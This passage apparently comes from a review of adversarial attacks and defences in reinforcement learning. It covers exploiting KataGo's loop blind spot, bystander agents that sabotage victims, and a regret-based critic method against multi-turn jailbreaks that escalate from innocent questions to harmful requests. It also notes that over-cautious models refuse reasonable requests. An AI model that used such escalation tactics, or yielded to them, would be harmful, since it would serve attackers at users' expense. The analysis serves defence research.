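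A designer could include the safety cost in the reward or limit a separate gap for the cost, but this works only for harms the designer has thought of. SA regularisation may have an advantage here because it discourages any change of action, whereas regret-based training deliberately tolerates changes that do not reduce reward. In the timed-attack experiment, RAD-CHT kept most of its score although the attacker often changed its actions. That is a good result only if the attacker's control over those actions does not matter. Nobody seems to have tested a regret-based defence against an attacker that tries to make the agent behave in a particular way.

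### Opponents who make legal moves

An opponent can exploit an agent without tampering with the agent's observations. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied such opponents in *Adversarial Policies* (2020). The attacker trains an opponent by reinforcement learning against one fixed victim, and the opponent's reward is the negative of the victim's. The opponent only has to find situations that this victim handles badly, so it doesn't have to be a good player in general.

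The most thorough tests of defences against such opponents come from Go. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, had a weakness in positions where stones form a closed loop, which an adversary learned to exploit with what researchers call a cyclic attack. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from hand-written positions based on that adversary's strategy. As human players found other versions of the attack, the developers added more positions, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

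*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that the retrained networks defended well against the original adversary but not against new ones. One new adversary won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo simulated 65,536 continuations ("visits") per move. That network had received more than twice as much adversarial training as the one from a year earlier, which Tony Wang and colleagues had tested with 4,096 visits. A human expert could reproduce the attacks, so they don't depend on a computer's precision.

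The paper tested two other defences, and newly trained adversaries beat both. One defence alternated between training an adversary and training the program to resist it. The other replaced the program's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of image-processing network.

Training on known opponents corrects the program's play only in the positions those opponents reach, so other opponents can still beat it. If the program learns to recognise those positions rather than to judge loops of stones correctly, a slightly different loop will still fool it. The attacker also starts again, this time against the updated program. GRAD's growing population is a more systematic response to the same problem, but Liang and colleagues note that its underlying algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case.

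### What a regret objective would change

No published experiment seems to have used a regret-based defence in Go. Suppose that for every opponent, some strategy almost always beats it, which is plausible for opponents that rely on one victim's blind spot. The best achievable win rate against each opponent is then close to 100%, so regret is approximately the program's loss rate. An earlier section showed that minimax regret and maximin lead to the same choice under these conditions, so the definitions suggest that a regret-based defence would do no better than maximin.

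The value gap is harder to apply in Go because there is no obvious "unattacked" game to use as a baseline. The May 2024 network won 44% of its games against the new adversary. The gap is 6 points if the baseline is the 50% it would win against a copy of itself, but 56 points if the baseline is a weak opponent that it always beats.

Regret could be more useful for choosing training positions. A search for high-regret positions, like the one MADRID runs for football, could replace the hand-written list. But the search needs a reference player without the same blind spot. Another KataGo network that misjudged loops in the same way would also lose, so the measured regret would be close to zero.

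Attackers don't need to play against the victim. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train bystanders that influence the victim only through their shared environment. The bystander can't see the victim's reward, so it learns from visible signs of failure, such as damage and delay. Peng and colleagues report that these bystanders reduced victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft II maps, by 80% on a simulated highway and by 40% at an intersection. They also report that, in a few experiments, existing defences did not stop the attacks.

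The driving tests used Highway-env, the family of simulators in which Belaire and colleagues tested RAD, so it should be fairly easy to run RAD against these bystanders. RAD's regret term assumes false observations, whereas here another car really is in the way. Still, a policy that keeps a safety margin for sensor errors may also be safer around bad drivers.

### From robots to conversations

*Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) applies the idea to language models. The attacker is a user who starts with innocent questions and works up to a harmful request over several turns. The hidden state is the user's intent. The model will refuse reasonable requests if it treats every user as malicious, but it is easy to exploit if it treats every user as harmless.

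Dialogue Critic-Guided Sampling (DCGS) leaves the language model unchanged. At each turn, the model writes five guesses about what the user wants. A critic, a small trained network attached to a language model, scores the guesses, and DCGS picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. The model then writes several replies based on that guess, and another critic helps select one. During training, a reply earns one point if a guardrail model rates it as safe and another if it helps a benign user.

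One version, VDCGS, scores guesses only by their expected future reward, Q. The regret-based version, RDCGS, adds the term

δ(s, z) = r(s, z) − min over k of r(s, z⁽ᵏ⁾) + γ · E[ δ(s′, z′) ]

where s is the conversation so far, z is the guess being scored and z⁽ᵏ⁾ are the sampled guesses. It then scores each guess by

β · Q(s, z) − (1 − β) · δ(s, z)

with β = 0.2. The formula resembles CCER, but the comparison is different. CCER asks how much less the same action would earn in a neighbouring state, whereas δ compares one guess with the worst of the others in the same conversation. A guess therefore has a high δ when it is *better* than the alternatives, and the score counts this against it.

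In the last turn of a conversation, where only immediate rewards matter, the score reduces to (2β − 1) · r plus a constant. At β = 0.2 that is −0.6 · r, so the guess with the lowest reward gets the highest score. If three guesses would earn 2, 1 and 0, the method would choose them with probabilities of about 16%, 30% and 54%. In earlier turns, the effect on later worst cases can offset this, but the published objective still seems to favour lower rewards. The code may differ from the formula, or the trained critics may not match their definitions. The paper's guarantee doesn't resolve the problem, because it covers improvement in this combined score, not in the reward itself.

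The method still did well in the experiments. Each cell shows the percentage of attacks resisted, then the percentage of benign requests completed. HarmBench contains only harmful requests.

| Dataset | RDCGS (with regret) | VDCGS (without regret) | CAT | DCR | TPO | SmoothLLM | GPT-4o, no added defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARES-18K | 62.5 / 95.0 | 56.1 / 97.5 | 65.0 / 80.0 | 17.3 / 82.8 | 14.0 / 95.0 | 2.0 / 45.0 | 5.0 / 90.0 |
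| WildJailbreak | 69.0 / 90.0 | 60.5 / 99.0 | 30.0 / 65.0 | 23.2 / 93.1 | 60.0 / 90.0 | 56.0 / 20.0 | 45.0 / 99.0 |
| RedBench | 64.6 / 95.0 | 56.6 / 97.5 | 34.4 / 75.8 | 56.7 / 99.0 | 52.1 / 99.2 | 15.0 / 63.0 | 8.8 / 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 68.1 | 44.5 | 26.2 | 49.0 | 38.9 | 13.7 | 5.0 |

RDCGS resisted the most attacks on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, the medical questions of CARES-18K, CAT resisted slightly more attacks but completed fewer benign requests. CAT is an adversarially trained version of Zephyr-7b, the model that DCGS also used. Some of the baselines were built for different problems. DCR aims to reduce needless refusals, and SmoothLLM aims to remove strings of text that trigger harmful answers. None of the baselines simply discards replies that the guardrail model flags, which would be an obvious alternative.

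The comparison with VDCGS is the best evidence on regret because the two versions differ only in the regret term. Across three base models and four datasets, adding the term increased the share of attacks resisted by 4 to 24 percentage points in 11 of 12 cases and reduced it by one point in the other. With Zephyr-7b, the term also reduced the share of benign requests completed by 2.5 to 9 points. Given the problem with the formula, it is unclear why the term helps.

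The critics also worked with a model they had not been trained on. When critics based on Zephyr-7b selected from text written by GPT-5.4-mini, the share of attacks resisted on CARES-18K rose from 45.9% to 58.1% without the regret term and to 75.5% with it. Asking GPT-5.4-mini to reason for longer raised the share only to 50.0%.

About a quarter of the attacks still succeeded in that best case, even though the attackers were not especially strong. They were language models instructed to begin innocently and build up to a request, and they did not learn from failed attempts. The test also judged replies by the same criteria used for the training reward, so the critics may have learned some of the judges' mistakes. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a well-defined reward, which makes it hard to extend to general use. A harder test would be to train the attackers by reinforcement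 learning against the finished critics, as SA-RL does with robots.
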